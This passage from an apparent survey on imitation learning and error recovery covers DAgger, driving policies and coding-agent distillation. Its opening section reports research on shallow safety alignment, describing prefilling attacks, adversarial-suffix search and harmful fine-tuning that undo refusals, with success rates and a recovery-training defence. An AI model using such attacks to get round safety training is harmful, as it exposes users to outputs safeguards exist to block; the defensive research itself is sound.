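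Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the model often continues it. A small amount of fine-tuning had a large effect on this kind of mistake.

The paper attributes this weakness to a lack of recovery demonstrations. People who write example answers do not start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. Training with rewards on the model's own answers does not provide such examples either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

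The researchers therefore built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. The other half, its input also contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and it learned to break off and refuse. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, so that its other behaviour would change little.

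The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat when the attacker supplied the opening.

| Tokens of harmful answer supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

In a general test of helpfulness, the model's answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before this training. The training also reduced the success of attacks that did not supply an opening. One of them searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and its success rate on one set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Attackers could still undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. All the openings in the table are shorter than the longest ones in training, so these results do not show whether the model would recover later in an answer.

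The correct label is as easy to find here as it is for a displaced car, because a refusal is the correct continuation of any harmful opening. This is probably also why 256 examples were enough. The model could already refuse and only had to learn to do so after such an opening, while Ye and colleagues' models had to find a different next step for each problem.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) starts from the same weakness and looks at signals already present in the model. It inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's reply into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last word of the answer, and the signal became clearer as the answer went on. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily at the start of a new reply than in the middle of their own.

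### Whether models learn the inserted mistakes

A model that learns to predict text with inserted mistakes might learn to make them. Driving methods avoid this in several ways. ALVINN's altered images show a displaced car but no action that displaced it, and *DART* records the driver's commands without the added noise. Bansal and colleagues gave perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy would not learn to reproduce the perturbations.

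For text, engineers can *mask* the mistakes, which means leaving them in the input but out of the loss. With $m_t=0$ for the tokens of a mistake and $m_t=1$ for all others, the loss becomes

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

When the mistake is masked from the loss, the model still learns to predict the correction from a prefix that contains the mistake, but it is not trained to predict the mistake itself. The 256 safety examples used this method. Masking was a sensible precaution, because fine-tuning the same model on 100 complete harmful answers raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Unmasked recovery examples might do less damage than complete harmful answers, since each one ends in a refusal.

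Ye and colleagues found that masking was generally unnecessary in pretraining. Suppose a problem has two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, and the training text contains an error half the time. A model that matches this text gives each correct step a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625. It never errs if it always takes the most probable step, but it errs half the time if it samples from its full distribution. Whether unmasked errors are safe therefore depends on how the model generates its answers, and on whether the errors are varied enough that no single one becomes the most probable step.

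When a fifth of the steps in training had an inserted error, Ye and colleagues' models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even without masking. When half of the steps had one, the models went back about two to four times per problem, and masking reduced that number.

Masking mattered more in LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest version, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 59.4% without masking and to 73.0% with it. In the largest, accuracy was 74.1% without masking and 77.3% with it. A small update may be enough to make a model produce more errors but not enough to teach it to correct them. A later section covers masking in software agents.

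Examples of correction may also change what a mistake in the prefix implies about its author. In Ortega and colleagues' account, a model that has made an error may continue as a careless author would. If errors in its training text are regularly followed by corrections, an error becomes evidence that the author is about to correct it. Masking preserves this benefit because the model still sees the error before it predicts the correction.

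### Artificial mistakes for agents

A coding agent's mistake affects both its prefix and its files, so an artificial mistake has to appear in both. Suppose an engineer has a recording of an agent fixing a bug in a time-zone module. The engineer could insert a wrong edit to the date module at turn 6 and a command that undoes it at turn 7. Version control guarantees that the undo command restores the files, so the command is as reliable a label as Pomerleau's steering correction.

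However, the agent in this example has no evidence that the edit was wrong. A model trained on many such runs might learn to undo good edits as readily as bad ones. The example would be better if the agent first ran the tests, saw a new failure and traced it to the edit. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the model always had such evidence, because it could check which quantities it had already calculated.

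An inserted edit may also look unlike an agent's real mistakes. A car's camera records the same view half a metre from the centre of the lane whether software or bad steering put the car there. But when an agent has reasoned its way to a wrong diagnosis, its prefix is full of plausible arguments for that diagnosis, and these would be missing if the wrong edit were chosen at random. Tsui found low correction rates for natural errors, which suggests that this difference matters.

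If the expert is a stronger model, an engineer can borrow from *DART* and have the expert supply the correction. The engineer replaces one of the expert's commands with a wrong one, runs it so that the files actually change, and has the expert continue from there. The engineer masks the wrong command in the loss, and the expert's next turns show the learner how to find and repair the damage. The engineer can make the mistakes realistic by taking them from the learner's own runs.

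## Expert corrections on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 to correct the mistakes a learner makes in its own runs. The method repeatedly runs the learner, has an expert label the situations the learner reaches, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

### The DAgger algorithm

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
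2. The expert and the current policy then share control of new runs. At each step of round $i$, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation in these runs, whoever was acting at the time.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

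Suppose the first policy drifts towards the kerb in a bend. The second round of training data then contains images from beside the kerb, each paired with the expert's steering back to the lane. The retrained policy gets through the bend but brakes too late at a junction, so the third round contains images from that approach, paired with the expert's braking.

The mixing parameter $\beta_i$ is 1 in the first round, when no policy exists yet, and its average over the rounds must approach zero. The simplest choice is to set it to 0 from the second round on. Lowering it more slowly, such as by halving it every round, keeps a weak early policy from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

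The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of online learning, where a learner repeatedly picks a policy, observes its loss and picks again. *Regret* is the amount by which the loss of these policies exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ in the situations that round $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ reached. If the learner acts alone, then over $N$ rounds

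$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\;=\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)}_{\epsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N$$

Each $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is a policy's loss in the situations it reaches itself, and behaviour cloning does not control this loss. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the single policy that best fits the data from all the rounds, and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. For suitable losses, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. After about $T$ rounds, at least one policy therefore has a loss close to $\epsilon_N$ in its own situations, and the recoverability bound limits that policy's extra cost to about $\mu T\epsilon_N$.

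The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The linear models that Ross and colleagues trained have such a loss, but neural networks do not, so the guarantee does not apply to them and is only a reason to try the method.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off the edge. The policy set the steering five times a second, using a linear function of a small image of the game. A person supplied the correct steering with a joystick. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

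Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and it never fell after 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of labelled driving. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

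In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up right against one had no example of what to do and got stuck. DAgger's policies learned to get free. Out of about 4,250 for a whole stage, they covered an average distance of 2,980 when the learner acted alone from the second round, and 3,030 when $\beta_i$ halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the expert freed Mario during data collection, which produced more varied examples.

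The third test, handwriting recognition, is the closest to text generation. A classifier read each word letter by letter, using its previous prediction as an input. Accuracy was 82.0% without the previous letter, 83.6% after training with the true previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Because each letter has its own image, the correct label was still available after a mistake, which is not the case when scheduled sampling is used on prose.

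DAgger can also settle on a bad policy, because $\epsilon_N$ compares policies only in the situations DAgger has collected. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three junctions and a learner that can only turn left at every junction or right at every junction. The expert turns left at the first junction. After that, left is correct on the left branch and right is correct on the right branch. By chance, a quarter of the expert's runs still end up on the right branch.

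If the only initial recording is one of these, its labels are one left and two rights, so the learner always turns right. Every later round produces the same three labels, so the learner keeps turning right. More recordings of the expert would have shown that always turning left is better. This failure depends on misspecification, since a more flexible policy could turn left at the first junction and right at the others.

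### Human experts and takeovers

A planning program can label any situation equally well, but people steer by watching what their steering does. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver who labels the learner's run gets no such feedback when $\beta=0$, because the car never carries out the driver's commands. With a larger $\beta$, control switches at random between driver and learner, so the car obeys the driver only some of the time. This feels like a delay in the steering, and drivers tend to overcorrect.

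Laskey and colleagues measured the effect with ten students who each trained two policies for a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. For the first policy, the student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For the second, trained with DAgger, the student gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, watching each at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. The demonstration-only policies succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%.

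Afterwards, five of the students tried to reproduce their own earlier movements in the labelling program. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Poor labels were probably only part of the reason for the lower success rate, since the robot's mistakes also led to situations that needed more complicated movements. In a simulated grid world with a program as the expert, DAgger did better than cloning with a linear learner, and the two did equally well when the learner was flexible enough to copy the expert.

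In Kelly and colleagues' method, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then takes over, drives normally until the car is safe again, and returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data, so every new example shows how to recover from one of the learner's own mistakes.

They tested it on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. All the policies started from the same 10,000 examples of human driving and had five further rounds of training with up to 2,000 examples each. In simulation, the takeover method learned faster than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained more control. A real test car then drove about a kilometre with each policy, among simulated obstacles:

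| Training | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions. They also used the takeovers to estimate risk. The policy was a group of networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed whenever the person took over, then used those records to set a threshold. In simulation, runs that started in situations with disagreement above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as the others.

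People need time to react before they take over from the learner, so the learner's last actions before a takeover are often the ones that caused the trouble, and no expert has labelled them. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) compares several ways to handle this. IWR also trains on the learner's own actions before the takeover, but at a lower weight. Sirius removes a short stretch just before the takeover. OLAF, the system the paper introduces, relabels that stretch using the person's verbal description of what the robot should have done.

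Every takeover also interrupts the supervisor's other work, and every switch of control causes a delay, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *LazyDAgger*. Their method therefore tries to reduce the number of switches.

### Retraining a driving model on its own turns

*LaWanle* (Gao and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent driving example, avoids these problems by using a map as the expert. It examines why leading driving models fail at simple turns. Four of the models succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns in the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM. In simulators that rebuild real streets and let the model drive, six leading models passed only 36% of turns on average.

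The failures began with small errors in the junction itself. Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entry. The models then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. When they rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, about half of the failed turns they tested succeeded.

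They then retrained the model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system built to keep a car in its lane, not to turn at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained the remaining 5% of the weights, first on recorded human driving and then with DAgger. In each DAgger round, the latest policy drove through simulated scenes, and a program with access to the map labelled every state with a path back to the lane. One round used scenes from the nuPlan recordings and four used the AlpaSim simulator. The final training run used the data from all five rounds.

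| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's model as released | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After both stages of training | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Best other model | 66% | 41% | 68% |
| Recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On AlpaSim, training on human recordings raised the pass rate from 19% to 51%, and the closed-loop stage raised it to 76%. The improvement carried over to the other two simulators, which were not used for training. When Gao and colleagues repeated the training without the samples from the policy's own states, the pass rate was 9 to 15 points lower on each benchmark, so these samples explain a substantial part of the gain.

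Gao and colleagues also tried the kind of artificial mistake described in the previous section. They pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy further on returning to it. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes on AlpaSim, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But in normal driving it did not pass more turns on any benchmark, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower.

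Part of the reason was that the policy had learned to find its way back by relying on the navigation route, which was accurate in the new training data but can be metres from the lane at corners on Odyssey. The route was an unintended cue, much like the smeared lane markings in ALVINN's altered images. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before, it still drove only 2 cleanly with the normal route, but 11 with an accurate one.

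This comparison used a single training run and a policy already trained with DAgger, so artificial mistakes may still help a policy without that training. Collecting the closed-loop data took only about 28 hours on one graphics processor because the map provided the answer in every state, which is possible in few tasks outside driving.

### Switching from student to expert in software tasks

For software agents, the usual expert is a stronger language model. Lauffer and colleagues have the student model start a task, then have the expert model take over at a turn drawn at random from the first 30 and finish the job. The software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, without indicating that another model wrote the earlier turns.

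Standard DAgger would have the expert propose one turn after each of the student's. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the expert finish each run. Unit tests can be run on a finished program but not on a single turn, so they could now keep only the runs that passed every test. However, DAgger's guarantee no longer applies, because the later part of each run follows the expert's actions.

First they measured how far students drift. The students had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had already trained on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An embedding model turned the complete history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories have similar numbers. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the student's histories and another to the expert's, and computed the Fréchet distance between them:

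$$\lVert m_S-m_E\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the average of a distribution and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low. This is good evidence that cloned agents move away from their training data during a task. But the distance also includes harmless differences, such as reading the same files in another order, and it was measured on only ten software problems.

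The method was tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that people have checked. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs.

| Further training | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
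| 961 switched runs and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 switched runs and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

The student did better with 1,922 runs, half of them switched, than with 3,000 complete expert runs. In early experiments, a mixture of switched and unswitched runs worked better than either kind alone. For the smaller student, the expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model. This student solved 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while a published agent of the same size, trained by cloning on fewer runs, solved 15.2%.

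The comparison with published work is less clear at the larger size, because a cloned 32-billion-parameter agent scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%. The comparisons within the study are more reliable because they use one student and one test set-up.

Two details of the training mattered as much as the switch itself. Lauffer and colleagues masked the student's turns in the loss and removed runs in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files for at least 20 consecutive turns.

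| | Before training | Full method | Without masking | Without the loop filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, SWE-bench Lite | 13.3% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 32B student, SWE-bench Verified | 31.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 36.4% |

Without masking, the larger student lost nearly all the benefit of the expert's turns, while the smaller one was unaffected. When the students trained only on their own successful runs, the smaller one again hardly changed and the larger one got much worse. To improve, a student therefore needs better actions than its own to copy in the situations it reaches.

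The filter removed only 8.5% of the smaller student's runs and 3.6% of the larger one's, and all the removed runs had passed their tests. An agent can get stuck in a loop and still solve an easy problem. The run then contains dozens of nearly identical turns that all count in the loss, so training on it reinforces the loop. Without the filter, the smaller student performed worse after training than before.

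Later switches seemed to help slightly more. Students trained on equal numbers of runs with switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of tasks, respectively. The largest difference is only eight tasks out of 500.

The experts could not correct every run. On 2,308 problems taken from Claude's earlier runs, the student and Claude together solved 62%. Some of the failures would have happened anyway, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it on another attempt. In others, the student's wrong diagnosis or edits may have misled the expert, as wrong drafts misled the reasoning models in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

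### Scoring the student's own tokens

In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the whole run and the teacher scores each token. The method goes back to *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023). Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the same motivation as DAgger, that the student should learn in the contexts it will reach itself.

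The score compares the two models' probabilities for a token $a$ after the prefix $s$:

$$w(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Training raises the student's probability for tokens with a positive score and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Suppose the student generates "date.py" with a probability of 0.6, but the file is called "dates.py" and the teacher gives "date.py" a probability of only 0.05. The score is $\ln(0.05/0.6)\approx-2.5$. If the student instead generates "dates.py" with a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +1.1. The *reverse KL divergence* is the negative of this score averaged over the student's choices, and it is zero when the two models have identical probabilities.

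Unlike a corpus of human text, a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token after any prefix, though these probabilities may be unreliable if the prefix is very unusual. Chen and colleagues used this kind of training in their experiments with a teacher that could see the solution.

The teacher scores what the student wrote but does not show what the teacher would have written. If a student opens the wrong module and would almost never open the right one, it learns that its choice was poor without seeing the better one. Most of the penalty also falls on the few tokens that name the module, because the rest of the command is sensible given that name.

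According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later research, Thinking Machines Lab's version of on-policy distillation was 50 to 100 times as efficient as reinforcement learning, but the token-level signal was brittle on long tasks. A direct comparison with DAgger is available for one kind of long task, long software runs.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues follow the original DAgger algorithm more closely than Lauffer and colleagues do. Before each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher writes a turn in either case, and the student trains on all the teacher's turns. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion.

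They compared this with four other ways to train the same students. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful runs. GRPO rewards whole runs by their outcome, a form of reinforcement learning that the next section covers. In the takeover variant, which resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, the student acts for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes the run. The results are for 466 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

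| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover variant | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. The lead is less likely to be due to chance because it appears at both sizes. The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence, because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods could use 2,338. Supervised fine-tuning also had less data, since only 684 of the teacher's runs passed their tests, while the DAgger runs only had to end with a valid submission.

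In a second comparison, the methods used equal numbers of training examples. With about 3,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 20% of a 100-task subset after DAgger and 13% after on-policy distillation. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the gap to a *cold start*: a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck, so the teacher mostly scores runs that are unlikely to succeed. When the teacher takes some of the turns, the runs get further and contain more useful situations. With the most data, DAgger reached 26% and supervised fine-tuning 19%, down from a peak of 20% with less data.

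The divergence measurements show a similar pattern. Li, Qiang and colleagues had each trained 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 tasks on its own, and computed its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in these situations, and the divergence rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 examples.

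However, the student never acted alone during DAgger's data collection. The teacher's share of turns started at 100% and fell to 80% and then 60%, where it stayed for the last three of the five rounds. At 60%, the chance that the student takes the next five turns is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The data therefore contain many isolated mistakes by the student but few long sequences of them. This schedule also does not meet the original guarantee's requirement that the average $\beta$ approach zero.

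Even so, turn-by-turn mixing did better than the takeover variant, in which the student could make mistakes for dozens of turns. One possible explanation is that correcting small deviations early is more useful than learning to rescue a run that has gone badly wrong. For example, a coding agent that corrects its first wrong diagnosis never reaches the situations that diagnosis would have led to. However, the two variants also differed in how often the student acted, which could also explain the result.

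### What each method needs from its expert

| Method | Who acts | What the expert provides | Access to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | the expert | its own actions | recordings only |
| DAgger | expert and learner mixed, later mostly the learner | an action in every situation | answers on request, in any situation |
| Human-gated DAgger | the learner, until a person takes over | actions during takeovers | a person who watches throughout |
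| Lauffer and colleagues | the student, then the expert | all turns after the switch | text output |
| Li, Qiang and colleagues | student and teacher mixed | a turn at every point | text output at every turn |
| On-policy distillation | the student | a score for each token | the teacher's token probabilities |

A method can use only experts that provide the information it needs. Lauffer and colleagues' method needs only the expert's text, which is often all that companies provide when they sell access to their strongest models. On-policy distillation needs the probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote, so the teacher is usually an open model or the developer's own. A human expert can supply actions but not these probabilities.

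None of these methods removes the difficulty that Nguyen and colleagues found when the expert knows more than the learner. Recordings of the expert may be enough if the expert is perfect and the learner can copy it exactly.

### Who can correct the strongest agents

In both agent studies, the experts were stronger models than their students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet taught a 32-billion-parameter model, and models of about 30 billion parameters taught models of 4 to 8 billion. Small models can improve a great deal this way, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as the expert.

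A higher test score alone does not make a good teacher either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student did not encounter in training. An older or smaller model will seldom meet the second condition when the student is a leading agent, except perhaps in a speciality.

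A model can sometimes learn from a variant of itself. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters learned from a version that reasoned more briefly. The student's reasoning became shorter and its performance stayed the same, although the training included no reward for solving tasks. The training changed a habit without requiring the teacher to know anything the student didn't. If an agent can already correct its mistakes but rarely does, as with several models in earlier sections, a teacher of this kind might be enough to make it correct them more often.

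Lauffer and colleagues suggest three other experts but did not test them. The first is the same model with more computing time, which could try many continuations from a mistaken state and keep one that passes the tests. The second is a model given a hint about the solution. Hints are riskier, since Chen and colleagues' students learned to refer to solutions they had never received. The third is a human programmer.

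The human correctors in these studies worked with robots and cars, and some of the difficulties they faced would not affect programmers. A coding agent can wait while a person thinks, so reaction time and delayed steering do not matter. The person can also run a command and see the result before choosing the next one, which the students who labelled Laskey and colleagues' videos could not do. Taking over from the agent should therefore suit a programmer well.

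Time would be a bigger problem. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to read an agent's unfinished run and half an hour to complete the task. Producing 961 corrected runs, the number Lauffer and colleagues used, would take about 640 hours, and more if some attempts failed. The programmer would also have to write down the reasoning behind each command, or the agent would learn a correction without learning how to find it. Even then, the reasoning might differ too much from the agent's own for the agent to copy easily.

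The expert also has to recognise the mistake. Kelly and colleagues caution that their method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. A driver can see at once that a car is heading for the kerb. But a wrong edit by a strong coding agent may come with a convincing explanation and pass the existing tests, so a programmer may have to redo much of the work to see that it is wrong.

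## Training in simulation and with rewards

A learner can practise on its own mistakes without an expert watching if software can generate what follows each mistake and judge the learner's response. For driving, that software is a simulator. It may come with a source of correct actions, in which case the learner still learns by imitation. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a map to label every state with the correct action when they retrained openpilot's driving model. The software may instead only score what happens, for example by subtracting points for a collision. Learning from scores is called *reinforcement learning*. The policy tries different actions, and training makes those that lead to higher scores more likely.

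### comma.ai's two simulators

The company comma.ai develops openpilot and trains its steering policy in simulators made from recorded drives. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The *reprojective simulator* uses a recorded image and the estimated distance to each point in it to compute how the scene would look from another position. Pomerleau altered images in a similar way but treated the ground as flat.

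The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded one, so Goff and colleagues usually keep the two within four metres. Lighting looks wrong at night, and other drivers do not react if the simulated car swerves towards them. Because the flaws in the images grow with the car's displacement, the policy learned to predict the right action from them, just as ALVINN had used smeared lane markings. To prevent this, Goff and colleagues added noise to the output of the network that processes the images. The noise lets only about 700 bits through, so the policy receives less information about the flaws.

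The other simulator is a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. The main version had 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. A world model continues from its own output, so it has exposure bias too, and its images can degrade from frame to frame. To counter this, in 30% of the training examples Goff and colleagues added noise to the earlier frames and computed the loss only on the new one. They describe this step, which trained the model to produce a clean image from flawed earlier ones, as essential.

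Each simulated image needs a correct steering command for training. Goff and colleagues get it from a planning model that takes as input one second of the recorded future as well as the recent past. The model predicts a path from the car's current position to where the human driver was a few seconds later. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, this path leads back, and the policy trains on the corresponding action. Without the future input, the planning model did not steer back from bad positions. Although the recordings contain few recoveries, the car always reaches its own recorded future position, and the planning model can apparently use this pattern to steer there from a displaced start.

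The planning model therefore has information that the policy lacks, such as whether the driver was about to change lanes. For lane changes, Goff and colleagues remove this difference by sending the policy a signal beforehand.

They compared three policies in MetaDrive, a separate simulator that none of them had trained in:

| | Behaviour cloning | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
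| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy had the lowest error on recordings but failed most of the driving tests, which started the car at a small offset in its lane. comma.ai then gave the other two policies to 500 openpilot users for about two months. Over more than 40,000 trips with each policy, the system steered for 48% of the distance with the reprojective policy and 52% with the world-model policy. These figures show that people were willing to use both policies, but they do not measure safety. The users also supervised the car, and a conventional program controlled its speed.

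### Recorded drives as labels

Engineers can also take the correct action directly from the recording, as scheduled sampling does for text, but this causes the same difficulty. If the recorded driver turned left at a junction and the policy has gone straight on, following the recording would mean swerving back across the junction.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, keep the policy close enough to the recording for its labels to stay valid. Their models simulate road users by choosing among 2,048 tokens, each representing half a second of movement. At every step of a training rollout, their method, CAT-K, takes the model's $K$ most probable tokens and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded position. The label is whichever of all 2,048 tokens would bring the road user closest to the next recorded position.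 The simulated road user therefore makes the model's own small errors but still turns left where the recorded driver did. With $K=1$, the model always carries out its most probable token, and with $K=2048$, the method is the same as behaviour cloning.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one cloned model in different ways and scored how closely the simulated traffic matched real traffic:

| Fine-tuning | Realism score |
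|---|---|
| None | 0.758 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.759 |
| Rollouts with the most probable token | 0.636 |
| Rollouts with a random choice from the top five | 0.648 |
| CAT-K, $K=5$ | 0.742 |
| CAT-K, $K=32$ | 0.762 |

Training on unguided rollouts hurt performance far more than CAT-K improved it. But small differences matter on this scale. After training with CAT-K, a model with 7 million parameters scored higher on the public leaderboard than a 102-million-parameter model from the same family. In a separate test in which a policy drove a single car, CAT-K lowered the collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2%.

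Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, nevertheless got good results without steering the rollout back at each step. Their models predict several possible paths for the next six seconds. In training, the car follows one path for two seconds, the model predicts again from wherever the car ends up, and the loss compares the new prediction with the rest of the recorded drive. The two results are compatible because Yadav and colleagues only roll out the path initially closest to the recording, so a path that turns the wrong way at a junction is unlikely to receive the recorded turn as its label.

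The next table gives results on three sets of recordings when the models made a new prediction every half second.

| Recordings | Collisions, before → after | Off the road, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% → 3.08% | 5.65% → 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% → 2.92% | 22.28% → 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% → 2.35% | 16.67% → 15.07% |

"Before" means training on recorded situations only. On nuScenes, the two kinds of model collided equally often for the first 1.5 seconds, but by six seconds their collision rates differed by 1.7 percentage points. When the models predicted all six seconds at once, there was practically no difference. This is unusually direct evidence that the method reduces compounding error rather than just improving each prediction.

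The title refers to Yadav and colleagues' choice to block the training signal from passing back through the car's movement. Without the block, training can adjust an early prediction to make a later one easier, so the model learns to avoid the drift, or "regret" it, instead of learning to correct it. Models trained without the block had their fewest collisions at exactly the replanning interval used in training, while models trained with it also worked well at shorter intervals. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes a traffic simulation system, blocks the signal at the same point.

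Passing the training signal back through the simulated steps can also work. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) train a policy inside a world model that predicts a compact summary of the scene instead of an image. The policy learns to choose actions that bring this summary back towards those from the expert's drives, and the signal passes back through up to 12 steps. Trained on about 17 hours of simulated driving, the policy scored 70 in the CARLA simulator, compared with 61 for an earlier system of the same type. It also beat the same network trained by cloning. However, the steps covered only 1.2 seconds, and Popov and colleagues did not test other intervals.

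When rollouts are unconstrained, a teacher that can respond to any situation seems to work better than recorded driving. *OPTED* (2026) compares the two with equal training budgets, using a teacher that needs no camera images. Fine-tuning with this teacher raised one policy's score from 26.5 to 41.8 and another's from 3.9 to 37.1. These gains were larger than those from behaviour cloning or from recovery paths built from the recordings.

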